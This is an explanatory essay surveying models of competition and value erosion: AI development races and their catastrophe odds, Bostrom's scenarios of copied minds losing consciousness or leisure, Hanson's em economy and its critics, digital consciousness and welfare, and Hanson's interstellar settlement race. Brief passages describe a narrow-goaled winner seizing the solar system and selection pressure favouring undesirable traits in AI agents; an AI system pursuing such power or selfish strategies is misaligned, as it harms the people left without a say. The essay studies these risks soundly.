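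Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the reasons AI companies hurry. In the model, three companies race through the last stage of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 6%. If they still chose separately but speed no longer improved their odds of winning the commercial prize, the chance would be 12%. The prize therefore accounts for most of the difference between 75% and 6%. The rest arises because each company counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates, although the split depends on which cause Gan removes first.

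Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario and adjusted the importance of the prize until the companies raced at that speed, so these percentages are not forecasts. The direction of the result is more useful than its size, and it suggests another remedy. If every company published its discoveries immediately, nobody could get ahead and all three would slow to the common pace. In space, the equivalent would be sharing the designs for self-replicating machines, though that would also give them to anyone who wanted to misuse them.

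### A dangerous race or a dangerous winner

All these models are mainly about harm from the race itself, such as a disaster that more patient competitors would have avoided. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race between the United States and China would encourage secrecy and make it harder for them to cooperate on safety research. Debris in orbit would be another such harm, because it would leave everyone worse off, including the winner.

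A winner with narrow goals could do as much harm even if nothing went wrong along the way. For example, safety rules would not stop a country with no close rivals from building its machines slowly and safely, taking the whole solar system and using it only to glorify its ruler.

The two dangers can require opposite remedies. Armstrong and colleagues recommend that teams merge, which reduces the pressure to cut corners but leaves fewer people in charge of the result. Suppose one in five winners that avoid disaster would have narrow goals (an invented figure). For the five teams in the table with a 60% chance of disaster, the chance of a good outcome is then 40% × 80% = 32%. If all five merged and removed the risk of disaster entirely, they would improve on this only if the merged project had less than a 68% chance of having narrow goals. That is easy to achieve if members keep a real say in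 the project, but much harder if one of them ends up controlling it.

Fear of a bad winner can also drive the race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models this with a "winner's advantage" between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the winner takes everything. It assumes that a government either pauses completely or races with a 15% risk of catastrophe. A government may accept that risk if it expects to lose everything to its rival, but it has much less reason to if it expects to do tolerably well in second place. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that governments probably overestimate what they would gain by winning, and that by racing they make their opponents more likely to race.

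Whether second place would be tolerable in the solar system depends almost entirely on the winner's goals, because the winner would give up very little by being generous. The owner of a complete Dyson swarm could supply Earth with as much sunlight as it gets now using about half a billionth of the Sun's output. An owner who cared even slightly about the people there would presumably do so, but one who cared only about the total energy collected would not.

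## Copied minds working at subsistence: Bostrom's two scenarios

A Dyson swarm could power an enormous number of computers, and some of them might run minds. One proposed way to make such a mind is *uploading*, in which technicians would freeze a brain, slice it thinly, scan the slices and build a computer model of all the neurons and their connections. Nobody has done this with a human brain. If it ever works, an uploaded mind will be as easy to copy as an AI system.

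Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, considers what competition might do to a population of such minds. The essay describes two futures in which civilisation grows richer and more intelligent but loses everything that makes it worth having. Bostrom does not predict either future, but uses them to weaken the belief that evolution leads to better things because it once led from bacteria to people. That record is weak evidence because only survivors can look back on it, which is also true of humanity's survival of past wars. Even if past progress was inevitable, it might not continue.

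### Minds that hire out their own thinking

Bostrom calls the first scenario "The Mindless Outsourcers". Engineers learn to separate the parts of an uploaded mind, such as the part that does arithmetic, and to connect them to parts of other minds. Parts that follow a common standard can work with more partners, so they earn more. An upload can then rent a first-rate arithmetic module whenever it needs to do its accounts, instead of maintaining its own. Later it rents a language module, and eventually even the module that decides how it should run its life. Uploads who insist on doing their own thinking may enjoy it, but they pay more for the same result, and more efficient rivals gradually displace them.

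The economy might end up consisting of modules and combinations of modules, some of them far cleverer than any human. Bostrom compares these combinations to corporations, which contain conscious people but which most of us assume feel nothing themselves. If the modules felt nothing either, there would be immense wealth and nobody to enjoy it. Bostrom thinks a conscious machine would matter as much as a person, so the loss would come from the lack of consciousness, not from machines replacing people.

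Outsourcing a task makes sense only if the specialist saves more computing than it takes to explain the task and understand the answer. Suppose an upload needs 10 units of computing for a task and a specialist needs 6. If communication takes another 5 units, outsourcing takes 11 and the upload will keep the work. If a common standard cuts communication to 1 unit, outsourcing takes only 7. Bostrom grants that an arithmetic module might work well only with a particular language module. The most efficient bundle could then be about the size of a human mind, and the process would stop there. But the layout of human minds suits neurons, which nobody can copy or rewire at will, and the best layout for software may be quite different.

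The step from divided minds to unconscious ones is the least secure. Selection would remove consciousness only if consciousness used up resources, or if it did nothing useful and nothing stopped it from fading. Bostrom gives reasons not to rule out either condition, but he doesn't argue that either holds.

### Workers with no time off

In the second possible future, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", minds stay conscious but lose most of what people live for. Humans enjoy jokes, love, games, art, dancing and friendship because ancestors with these tastes left more descendants. The same tastes might not help minds compete in a digital economy, which might instead reward ceaseless, repetitive work aimed at "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

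This future requires less new technology, because nobody has to take a mind apart. It could come about because some people like to work more than others. Suppose 999 uploads double their numbers every year, while one workaholic puts all its earnings into copying itself and doubles every six months. After ten years, the workaholic's copies outnumber the others combined.

This is also why Bostrom doubts that society could prevent such minds from arising. Careful checking could eliminate copying errors, but some people alive today would happily give up leisure to make more copies of themselves, and such minds would arise if those people uploaded.

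### Why plenty might not last

Life in rich countries doesn't feel much like a struggle to leave the most descendants. Bostrom argues that this is because humans are in an "evolutionary disequilibrium", meaning that their inherited desires no longer match what would spread their genes. A man who wanted as many children as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, but hardly any men do. If technology and society stopped changing, selection would slowly remove this mismatch. People might evolve a direct desire for offspring or a dislike of contraception, or beliefs that favour large families might spread through upbringing.

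The Hutterites, a Christian sect opposed to contraception, averaged nine children per woman in a 1953 study that Bostrom cites. If 1% of a population had nine children per couple, everyone else had two, and all the children followed their parents' example, the large families would make up about 48% of the population after three generations and 80% after four. Children often abandon their parents' way of life, but an exact copy starts out with all of the original's preferences.

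Average income can rise only while output grows faster than population. At present, population growth is limited by people's desire for children and by biology, since a couple can have about one child a year and the child takes some fifteen years to mature. Copying would remove the biological limit. Suppose output doubles every year, which would be extraordinarily fast, but the number of uploads doubles every month. After a year there is twice as much output and 4,096 times as many uploads, so average income has fallen to 1/2,048 of what it was. In practice, copying would slow before then because many uploads could no longer afford the hardware to run another copy. A government that guaranteed every copy a minimum income would soon go bankrupt.

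Settling space would not help for long. The solar system contains about 10⁵⁷ atoms. If a population of copied minds started with one mind and doubled every year, it would reach about 1.6 × 10⁵⁷ minds (2¹⁹⁰) after 190 years, which is more than one for every atom. If it doubled every month, this would take less than 16 years.

Even settlers travelling at the speed of light could claim only a sphere whose radius grew by one light-year each year. If resources were evenly spread, the total within reach after *t* years would grow in proportion to *t*³. That total would rise by about 3% in the 101st year and 0.3% in the 1,001st, while the population would double every year if resources allowed. Better technology would only postpone the shortage. Running each mind on a hundredth of the resources would make room for less than seven more years of doubling.

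This arithmetic proves that unlimited copying can't continue, but it doesn't prove that everyone must end up poor, because people could limit copying. In comments on *Superintelligence 18*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, one reader suggested treating each original and all its copies as a single citizen. The group would share one vote and one basic income, and would have to support any copies it made.

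Suppose there are 1,000 such families, each with an income of 1,000,000 units. If 990 of them keep to ten members, each member gets 100,000 units. If the other ten families grow to a million members each, each of their members gets 1 unit. Then 99% of the families are rich, but 99.9% of all minds are in the poor ones. Another reader pointed out that small families would also have to defend their wealth against rivals who spent less on leisure. Somebody would therefore need the power to enforce the rules, and Bostrom argues that only a singleton, a world order with one highest authority, could do it.

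### Dying out or falling behind

Bostrom calls minds that remain conscious and keep interests beyond work "eudaemonic agents", and distinguishes two ways harder-working rivals could outcompete them. The eudaemonic agents could lose their resources and die out, as a less efficient species usually does. Or they could survive, perhaps with no drop in numbers, while their share of the world's wealth kept shrinking.

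To see why Bostrom considers the second outcome a disaster too, suppose 1,000 units of resources are available and each group starts with 1. The workers double their holdings every month and the eudaemonic agents every two months. After about ten months, every unit has an owner, and the workers hold 969 while the eudaemonic agents hold 31. Nobody has stolen anything, and the eudaemonic agents have 31 times what they started with. But without the workers, they would have owned all 1,000 units after about ten more months.

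Eudaemonic agents could still grow richer as their share of wealth shrinks. If unconscious robots doubled total wealth and took 40% of it, the agents would have 20% more than before. Bostrom accepts that such robots could be useful to them, but robots that take more wealth than they add would be a danger.

Extinction is also less certain than the comparison with species suggests, because minds, unlike plants, can bargain. In a war over resources, the sides would probably not divide neatly into hard workers and everyone else. Bostrom suggests that advanced minds might be able to prove that they had permanently committed to an alliance. Some eudaemonic agents could then join the winning side on good terms and stay safe afterwards, though the war might be ruinous.

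### Hanson's contented workaholics

The economist Robin Hanson starts from much the same technology and reaches a happier conclusion. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes a world of "ems", short for brain emulations. Employers copy ems to fill any job that pays more than an em costs to run, so wages fall. Hanson expects almost all wages to lie within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once ems of 1,000 different people compete for work and engineers have found 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds. An extract on the economics site Econlib adds two conditions, that enough ems agree to copy themselves and that they don't organise to avoid competing with one another.

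Ems would be poor in that they would have to work most of the time, perhaps 12 hours of each day as they experienced it. But they would not go hungry or fall ill, and they would spend their free time in beautiful virtual surroundings. Most would be copies of a few very productive people who liked working. Hanson forecasts that about 1,000 originals and their copies would earn most of the wages. A thousand people is roughly one in eight million of those now alive, so employers could find very unusual temperaments without redesigning anyone's mind.

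The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), argued that such strong selection undermines many of Hanson's predictions. He said Hanson often reasons from what humans typically do, whereas employers would choose the most robot-like humans, who have little personal life and serve without complaint. Hanson expects the best workers to be married, religious, sociable and agreeable. The disagreement is partly factual, about what makes people productive, but studies of today's workers can't settle it because so few of those workers would be among the chosen 1,000.

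The psychiatrist Scott Alexander raised a different worry in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016). An employer able to adjust minds could remove workers' sexual desire, give them something like a permanent stimulant with no bodily side effects, and control their sense of reward. Workers who thought only about the task in front of them might as well be machine parts. Alexander saw almost no interesting difference between such a world and an economy with no people.

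Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that many supposed distractions are useful. Breaks make people more productive, wandering minds notice hidden problems, and office friendships help people get things done. Love and sex can help keep useful relationships going. Hanson added that most of the people we admire are workaholics, including Alexander, who wrote long essays while holding a demanding job.

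That is a good answer for minds that nobody knows how to redesign, and *The Age of Em* assumes that brains are too complicated for more than small changes. The answer is less convincing over longer periods. A commenter on Hanson's reply noted that a single em able to do the same work on 10% less computing power could take over an industry, so the reward for finding such an improvement would be huge. Alexander pointed out that researchers could test adjustments on thousands of identical copies and restore any copies that went wrong.

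In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson said the whole em era might last only a year or two. In his forecast, ems typically think 1,000 times faster than humans, so they would experience that period as one or two thousand years. That seems long enough for them to learn a lot about redesigning minds. Hanson's forecast and Bostrom's scenarios could therefore both come true, one after the other. Hanson offers no assurances about what would follow.

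The forecast also assumes that ems arrive while other AI is less than halfway to human ability. This now looks very unlikely, because AI software has advanced much faster than brain emulation. The population arithmetic would apply to AI systems too, but evidence about human workers is a weak guide to minds that were never human, which might not need breaks or friendship.

### Showing off, trust and kindness

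Some apparently useless traits and behaviours survive fierce competition because they signal an individual's quality. Only a healthy peacock can bear the burden of its tail, so the tail is a reliable sign of health. Dancing, joking and writing poetry may advertise human qualities in the same way. If future minds also had to prove their worth, play might survive as a form of display, and perhaps consciousness with it.

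Bostrom does not rule this out but gives three reasons for doubt. First, much of the display in nature serves to attract mates, and uploads would not need mates to reproduce. Second, an auditor might be able to inspect a mind directly and certify its abilities, much as a bank prefers to check a customer's accounts rather than judge their wealth by an expensive watch. Third, some displays have little value in themselves. At potlatch ceremonies in the American Northwest, for example, rival Kwakiutl chiefs publicly destroyed large amounts of their own property.

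Hanson likewise expects ems to show off less than humans do, because they would be poorer and would already know one another well. An employer that had hired a thousand copies of the same person would have little need to test another. Hanson does expect groups of copies to pay for young members to do impressive things, so that older copies can boast about them. But a million copies could boast about the same achievement, so most of them could keep working.

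Cooperation has better prospects, since groups that work together usually beat individuals who don't. Optimists about a world of competing AI systems point out that human kindness, loyalty and fairness evolved under harsh competition. Competition can also preserve variety. When one species of plankton becomes very common, others gain by exploiting its weaknesses, which helps many species survive in the same water. Carlsmith similarly imagines that a hyper-competitive world might contain many changing strategies, like an ecosystem, instead of copies of one perfect design.

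Human morality may also depend on human limitations. Suppose cheating a partner gains 10 units if it goes unnoticed and loses 100 if it's noticed. Cheating is worthwhile only when the chance of being caught is below about 9%. People who can't tell safe occasions from dangerous ones, and know only that the average chance is 20%, lose an average of 12 units each time they cheat. They do better by following a rule against cheating, and may come to value honesty for its own sake. A mind that could pick out occasions with a 1% chance of being caught would gain almost 9 units on average from each, so it would do better without the rule.

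Trust could also weaken if one agent became much stronger than another, because the stronger agent wouldn't need to keep the weaker one's goodwill. If minds could read one another perfectly, they might cooperate all the time without needing loyalty or a conscience, or they might merge instead. Recognisable values therefore seem most likely to evolve among separate agents of similar strength who meet repeatedly and can't calculate everything. Advanced AI systems may not fit that description.

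Even then, cooperation might not be the kind that people value. Many would say that someone who helps a friend only while it benefits them was never a friend. Companies have reputations and keep agreements, yet hardly anyone would be pleased by a future with companies and no people. Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, expects powerful agents to keep returning favours but doubts that compassion for the powerless will last, because the powerless have nothing to offer in return. Carlsmith shares this doubt. The way humans treat other animals also gives little reason for optimism.

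Researchers can test some of this. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that selecting AI agents for how well they do against others can favour undesirable traits, but notes that such selection may be quicker and easier to study than biological evolution. In the experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, selection made agents more cooperative when enforceable contracts were available and more selfish when they weren't. Such tests can measure whether agents cooperate, but not whether they care about each other.

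Carlsmith finds it harder to believe that pleasure and beauty would survive. Some people see beauty in anything well suited to its purpose, such as a gazelle, but Carlsmith does not find missiles beautiful and thinks factories are only all right. Carlsmith concludes that a world of unrestricted competition might be tolerable, perhaps as mixed as nature is now, but could plausibly be so bad that nobody should simply let it happen. Tomasik is wary of theoretical arguments for any dramatic change because one can often easily construct an equally convincing argument for the opposite, a caution that applies to the optimists as much as to Bostrom.

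### Whose welfare counts?

Whether anything valuable remained in such a world would depend partly on which minds were conscious. According to *computational functionalism*, consciousness depends on what a system computes, not on what it is made of. If so, a faithful upload should be conscious. But as *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) explains, someone can accept this theory and still deny that ordinary digital computers can be conscious. Others reject the theory but think digital computers with the right hardware could be conscious.

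If ordinary computers can't be conscious, uploads that run on them never feel anything, and that includes Hanson's contented workers. The catastrophe would then happen when uploads replaced people, before any upload had outsourced any of its thinking. Caplan complained in another post for Econlib that *The Age of Em* quietly assumes ems are as human as we are and has very little about the lives of biological people. Hanson regarded this as a complaint about language and emphasis, but it matters more than that because the book's favourable verdict depends on the ems' experiences being real.

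Carlsmith suggests the opposite, that any intelligent agent able to model and reflect on itself may be conscious. Consciousness would then persist for as long as competition favoured such agents, although a narrow module might not be one of them. *On the evolutionary cognitive pressure for experiential awareness* (2025) argues instead that engineers could build systems at any level of intelligence that are not aware of their own experience. If so, "The Mindless Outsourcers" is possible. Whether competition would favour such systems depends on whether awareness uses resources.

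Experts have not settled the matter. Most participants in a survey, *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), favoured the view that conscious computer systems are possible in principle. In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) combined several leading theories to judge whether particular systems are conscious. They concluded that the evidence was against the language models of 2024 being conscious, but not decisively.

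The verdict also depends on which theory of welfare is right. Some philosophers hold that a life goes well if it contains pleasant experiences, others that it goes well if people get what they want, and others that it needs certain goods, such as love and knowledge, whether or not anyone wants them. The table shows what each view implies about the worlds in this debate.

| World | Pleasant experience | Getting what one wants | Love, play, art and similar goods |
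|---|---|---|---|
| Ems who enjoy long hours | Good | Good | Partly good |
| Conscious workers who feel almost nothing | Almost worthless | Good if they want to work | Almost worthless |
| Unconscious outsourcers | Worthless | Good only if unconscious wants count | Worthless |

An example from Carlsmith tests the middle view. Two unconscious agents, one that wants staples and one that wants paperclips, could trade to their mutual benefit and build ever more factories. Anyone who counts every satisfied preference would have to call this a thriving world. Most people would probably take it as a reason to count only the preferences of conscious beings.

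Alexander accepts that a utilitarian would find it hard to object to ems who are truly happy to work 18 hours a day, but points out that the dystopia in *Brave New World* also offers security and full employment. Hanson asks readers to consider the ems' lives from the ems' own point of view before rejecting them, since foragers might have been just as horrified by farmers' lives. This is reasonable advice, but if employers chose or adjusted minds to be content, the ems' contentment would be poor evidence that they had lost nothing.

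The comparison also depends on population size. Suppose a trillion ems each have a welfare of 1, while ten billion people without ems would each have a welfare of 50. The ems have twice as much welfare in total but only a fiftieth as much on average, and philosophers disagree about which measure should count. Some ems' lives could also be worse than not existing. Tomasik suspects that fast learning requires suffering. If so, highly competitive minds might suffer a lot, and ending competition would not necessarily end the suffering.

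In Hanson's economy, ems do most of the work through "spurs", copies they make for a short task and often delete afterwards. Many of these tasks take about an hour of the spur's subjective time. Hanson expects ems to regard the end of a spur as an hour they will not remember. Anyone who regards it as a person's death would have to count a death for almost every hour of work.

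## Settling the stars at maximum speed: Hanson's model

Settling other stars would not keep a fast-growing population of copied minds rich for long. Suppose civilisation spreads from star to star for a very long time and nobody controls who goes where. Hanson (1998) argues in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* that the settlers at the front would come to be those who spend almost everything on reaching the next star sooner.

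### What Hanson assumes

A probe lands in an unclaimed star system, builds industry from local material and eventually launches its own probes towards stars further out. Hanson assumes that settlers have different values, or values that can change, and that colonies are independent enough to act on them. Settlement also has to continue for enough generations for the faster colonies to pull ahead before they meet another civilisation.

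Hanson's model assumes that nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed systems, so the first probe to arrive gets everything there. Hanson thinks such rights would be especially hard to enforce against probes moving at a large fraction of the speed of light. The model also assumes that technology has stopped improving, which Hanson considers plausible once engineers know the laws of physics well and have explored most possible designs. It begins with identical star systems and uniform space between them to keep the mathematics manageable.

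### One survivor per system

The main quantity in the model is a growth factor, the number of probes from one colony that can expect to survive the journey:

*G* = *R* / (*C* × *A*)

Here *R* is the resources a colony can devote to probes, *C* is the amount each probe requires, and *A* is the number of probes the colony must launch for one to survive. The colony therefore launches *R*/*C* probes.

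Suppose a colony launches a million probes, and collisions and breakdowns destroy half of those remaining every five light years. About 1,000 survive a journey of 50 light years and about one survives a journey of 100, so *G* is about 1,000 for the shorter journey and about 1 for the longer.

Settlers advance more slowly if each colony aims to found a thousand others rather than one, because they travel in shorter steps and stop more often to build probes. Suppose each colony needs 70 years to build its probes, which then fly at half the speed of light. In steps of 50 light years, which yield about a thousand new colonies each time, the settlers spend 70 years building and 100 flying, so they advance at 29% of the speed of light on average. In steps of 100 light years, which yield about one, they advance at 37%. Steps of 110 light years would be slightly faster, but only about one colony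 in four could expect a successor, so the settlers would soon die out.

The same reasoning applies to any frontier. If *G* were above 1, some settlers could launch earlier or fly further, still keep up their numbers, and leave the rest behind. If it were below 1, their numbers would shrink. At a stable frontier, settlers must therefore

maximise *x* / *T*, subject to *G* = 1

where *x* is the distance from one generation of colonies to the next and *T* is the time between them. On average, exactly one probe from each system succeeds. (With a million probes that each have a one-in-a-million chance, about 37% of colonies would have no successor, and colonies lucky enough to have two or more would make up for them.)

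Settlers must also decide when to launch. The table gives invented figures for a colony that grows slowly at first, then fast, and finally runs short of easy resources. Its probes have the same speed and losses as before.

| Years spent building | Probes launched | Distance at which one survives | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 50 light years | 33% of light speed |
| 70 | 1 million | 100 light years | 37% of light speed |
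| 200 | 10 million | 116 light years | 27% of light speed |

The colony does best to leave after its period of fast growth. More generally, Hanson proves that if the risk per light year is constant, frontier colonies never launch until their growth has begun to slow. If the first settlers behaved the same way, they would not leave our solar system in earnest until economic growth here slowed.

Suppose a colony keeps half its resources for its inhabitants and launches only 500,000 probes. This shortens its range by five light years, and if its descendants do the same, they advance about 1.4% more slowly. But by the time the frontier is 10,000 light years from home, they are about 135 light years behind it. That is more than one step, so the best systems they reach are already taken. The winners have put twice as many resources into probes to travel 1.4% faster. Carlsmith's locust makes a similar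 trade when it burns a galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner.

A colony can also build fewer, tougher probes. If better shielding meant that half were lost every ten light years instead of every five, getting one probe across 100 light years would take about 1,000 launches instead of about a million. The colony could then put up to 1,000 times as many resources into each probe without being worse off. Doubling toughness reduces the number needed to its square root, so in Hanson's example, a trillion ordinary probes are as effective as a million that are twice as tough, or a thousand that are four times as tough.

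### The quiet region behind the wave

Bad luck with launches and landings pushes some settlers behind the front, where other colonies have already taken many systems. Hanson therefore multiplies *G* by *Q*, the chance that a probe finds its target unclaimed. *Q* is 1 at the very front and lower behind it.

To make up for a low *Q*, settlers stay longer at each system before launching and accept poorer systems. If they can't change how tough their probes are, they also send more probes at lower speeds. Their numbers grow, but each generation falls further behind. They value a new colony by how close to the front it will be when its probe lands, however far in the future that is.

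Some systems are never settled because, as unclaimed systems become rare, the chance of finding one eventually becomes too small to justify sending more probes. Settlers in a hurry also ignore resources that take a long time to exploit, which might include most of a star's light and mass. If launching probes uses up the resources that allowed fast growth, anyone left behind wants to leave as soon as possible.

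Hanson therefore predicts large quiet regions with few inhabitants and vast unused resources. Most of the matter could survive the process, which the paper compares to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks standing.

This prediction assumes that settlers who fall behind keep the values of their ancestors at the front. Critics on a mailing list found that absurd, because life fills every available niche. Hanson agreed in *Re: predictions if wave passed here* (Hanson, 2000) that all niches probably fill up in the end, but asked how long it would take. Frontier settlers descend from a long line of colonists who kept moving, so some of them would have to change before they settled down. Hanson guessed that most of the people filling those niches would instead come in slower waves from the original home.

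A second wave at less than 79% of the speed of the first would cover less than half as much space at any given time, since volume depends on the cube of distance. But it would still arrive eventually. If the first wave moved at 37% of the speed of light, it would pass a system 10,000 light years from home after about 27,000 years. A second wave at 79% of that speed would arrive some 7,000 years later, after a quiet period that is long by human standards.

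### Frontier settlers and those who stay behind

*The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008) describes how such settlers might live a million years from now. Life at the front is about as hard as it has been for most wild animals and most people in history. Settlers spend little on luxuries and don't care what condition they leave a system in. Those nearest the front have the highest status, and people further back take desperate gambles to catch up. Some groups might cooperate closely along a shared path to keep outsiders away and avoid sending two probes to the same star.

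Hanson allows that these settlers may find happiness and nobility in lives that seem ordinary to them. He expects the same of hard-working ems.

The more important change from the 1998 paper is that a colony that has already fallen far behind the front can leave a few settlers in place with almost no effect on the race. Even if this happened at only a few systems, those settlers could build up their industry and then repopulate the neighbourhood. Hanson writes that the regions behind the front would then be "lively and full" rather than dead and empty.

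The first people to stay in a system would also be hard to remove. Hanson assumes that defending even a moderately developed system takes far fewer resources than sending enough probes across interstellar space to conquer it. Competition at the front selects only weakly against leaving people behind, so it has little influence over what those people value, and Hanson calls their strategies "somewhat arbitrary".

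Most of the settled volume will eventually lie far behind the front. If Hanson's later account is right, the race determines how people live only in a relatively thin shell, and almost everything else is left to settlers the race has barely selected. The outlook would then be much less bleak than the first paper suggests, though the settlers who stay could have bad values as easily as good ones.

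### Why absent aliens tell us little about our future

Hanson originally wanted to explain why we see no aliens. Some astronomers had suggested that only peaceful civilisations with little desire to expand would last long enough to settle the galaxy. Hanson thought these astronomers were relying on intuitions about society, and that economics could provide a better analysis.

One puzzle was why so much starlight was going to waste. A survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars had found that local matter intercepted less than 1% of each star's light. On Hanson's account, a wave of settlers could have passed through long ago, ignored resources that were slow to exploit, and happened to miss our solar system. If so, astronomers might find a distant wall of activity at the wave's current front, and a shortage nearby of whatever supports fast growth. They might also find abandoned mines or wrecked probes.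 Hanson proposed these as future tests and did not claim that anyone had seen such signs.

Even in 1998, Hanson accepted that there was no puzzle if star systems hardly ever produce a civilisation that spreads. There are other explanations too. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) cites models in which stars drift and settlements eventually die out, so Earth could lie in an unvisited gap between inhabited regions. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) suggests that machines might spread without making changes large enough for us to notice.

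Hanson later proposed a different explanation, that our region looks untouched because nobody has arrived yet. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) assumes that expanding civilisations visibly change the regions they control and prevent new ones like ours from arising there. On this account, we see none because they expand at more than half the speed of light, so they would probably reach us soon after we could first see them. The paper uses Hanson's 1998 work only to explain how a frontier can keep a steady speed, with settlers stopping to develop local resources before each new journey.

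If many people stayed behind, that would be another problem for the original explanation, because inhabited regions should be easier to notice than empty ones. Hanson could suggest only that powerful weapons, and colonies hiding from them, might somehow explain why we haven't noticed any.

The empty sky therefore gives us almost no reason to believe that our descendants would race in this way, so the argument has to depend on its assumptions.

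### How plausible are the assumptions?

Biologists have tested whether a moving front selects for speed. Ochocki and Miller (2017), in *Rapid evolution of dispersal ability makes biological invasions faster and more variable*, let bean beetles spread along rows of connected dishes for ten generations. In nine populations, the beetles bred wherever they ended up. In another nine, the researchers shuffled the beetles' positions every generation so that fast movers could not gather at the front. The unshuffled populations spread 8.9% further on average.

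But the unshuffled populations also varied far more in speed, with a variance 41 times as large, and they included the two slowest populations. Often only one or two beetles reached a new dish first, so luck may have decided which traits spread. Luck would matter in the same way if only one probe succeeded in each star system, though it would matter less if many lines of colonies advanced side by side. Selection might therefore take many generations to produce the fastest settlers.

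A simulation of interstellar settlement gives weaker support. In *Virulence as a Model for Interplanetary and Interstellar Colonisation* (Starling and Forgan, 2013), exploitative civilisations, which exhaust their home planets, do worse than sustainable ones when all of them stay in their own planetary systems. The exploitative civilisations become the most numerous type once the maximum travel speed reaches about a ten-thousandth of the speed of light. Their success follows largely from the simulation's rules, which let only exploitative civilisations travel between stars and make the most exploitative travel fastest.

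Hanson's model also requires colonies' values to vary enough for selection to act on them, yet be stable enough to pass on. Exact copying helps with stability but produces little new variety. Hanson replies that one or two colonies determined to win at any cost would be enough, given enough generations. Preventing the race would require nearly all settlers to share the same restraint. A strong central government might achieve this if it acted before the first fast settlers escaped.

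The assumption that settlers who fall behind keep their ancestors' values looks weaker. *After the games are over* (Perkins, Boettiger and Phillips, 2016) uses a mathematical model to suggest that this depends on whether speed comes at the expense of breeding or competing. If it doesn't, fast-moving animals stay common in the places they reached first, but if it does, they soon become less common there once the front has passed.

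Cane toads in northern Australia seem to fit the second case. Kelehear and Shine (2020), in *Tradeoffs between dispersal and reproduction at an invasion front of cane toads*, dissected more than 1,200 toads from one area as the invasion moved through. Over three years, females' legs became shorter relative to their bodies, and males' sexual traits became stronger. The links between speed and breeding were weak in individual toads, and Kelehear and Shine could not tell whether the changes were genetic. Still, no marked toad stayed for more than a year, so the later toads were new arrivals rather than pioneers that had changed. This resembles Hanson's guess that slower waves would do most of the filling in.

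Expanding quickly through space leaves a colony with fewer resources to develop its own system, because it has to use them on probes. Settlers who prefer development should therefore have the advantage once the front has moved on, if they can find systems that are unclaimed or poorly defended.

It seems fairly safe to assume that colonies would be independent. An order from home would take at least 10,000 years to reach a colony 10,000 light years away, and any punishment would take longer still. However, settlers could carry rules with them, and if their designers had made them want to follow those rules, nobody would need to enforce them.

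Early on, though, better technology can make up for a late start. A probe flying 100 light years at half the speed of light takes 200 years. If engineers at home then develop one that flies at 60% of light speed, they can launch it up to 33 years later and still arrive first. While technology improves this quickly, the richest and most advanced worlds can overtake anyone who leaves too soon. Hanson's race therefore comes much later than a technological explosion, though decisions made during the explosion might determine who takes part.

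The rule that the first arrival keeps everything depends on how well colonists can defend a system. A colony that has just spent all its resources on probes may have little left for defence. If conquest took few resources, slower settlers who had saved theirs could take the colony's system, and speed would be much less of an advantage. Long-distance weapons might also destroy colonies that nobody could profitably invade.

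Finally, small differences in speed matter only if there is enough room for them to add up, and critics doubt that burning extra resources would gain anyone much when the reachable universe is limited. Hanson claimed only at least a 5% chance that the model would apply well to at least 5% of our descendants, and no calculation supports these figures. The mathematics has also had little formal scrutiny. Hanson said in a mailing-list message, *Burning Cosmic Commons* (1999), that the journal Icarus had asked for a revised version of the paper, but Hanson and colleagues still cited it as a preprint in 2021.

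### Is anything of value lost?

Hanson derives how settlers at the front would behave. His equations don't include happiness, beauty or any other good that a colony might produce, so they can't show whether this future would be a bad one. He explicitly declines to praise or condemn it, because how attractive it is depends on the realistic alternatives.

The clearest loss is the resources spent on speed. In the example with a million probes, a colony that used all its resources would lose 999,999 probes. If every colony kept half its resources instead, the frontier would advance 1.4% more slowly, and no colony would fall behind the others. Settlers who wanted the resources for anything besides expansion would gain from an agreement to do this, so for them the race is negative-sum.

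The empty regions are a less certain loss. Later settlers could still use their matter and starlight, although the light emitted before then would be wasted. If good people arrived after 7,000 years, much less would be lost than if nobody ever came, or if settlers with worthless aims took the systems first and could hold them indefinitely. Only the last two outcomes would last long enough to count as value erosion.

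An agreement to save resources would be easiest to reach early. Over many generations, selection would fill the front with settlers who cared about little except staying there, and they would have no reason to sign.

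## Can a civilisation that wants good lives keep pace with one that only expands?

Settlers who want good lives would not need an agreement if they could stay at the front of the expansion, and in 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman argued that they could. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that begin settling an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want star systems full of people leading rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible. Shulman expected the Eudaimonians to do almost exactly as well as the Locusts, because they too can expand at nearly full speed and wait until they reach the most distant galaxies available before they start creating happy lives.

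### Expanding first and living well later

Both sides would send out self-replicating probes. Each probe needs an AI, star maps and extensive engineering knowledge, so an extra instruction to create happy lives later might add a billionth to the data on board. Data storage is a small part of a probe compared with engines, fuel and shielding, so Shulman guessed that the instruction might slow a probe by one part in a trillion. Over ten billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall 0.01 light years behind the Locusts and, at close to the speed of light, arrive less than four days after them.

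If the first side to reach a galaxy takes everything, arriving even four days late could mean losing it. But chance events such as collisions would change arrival times by far more than four days, so each side would be almost equally likely to reach a given galaxy first.

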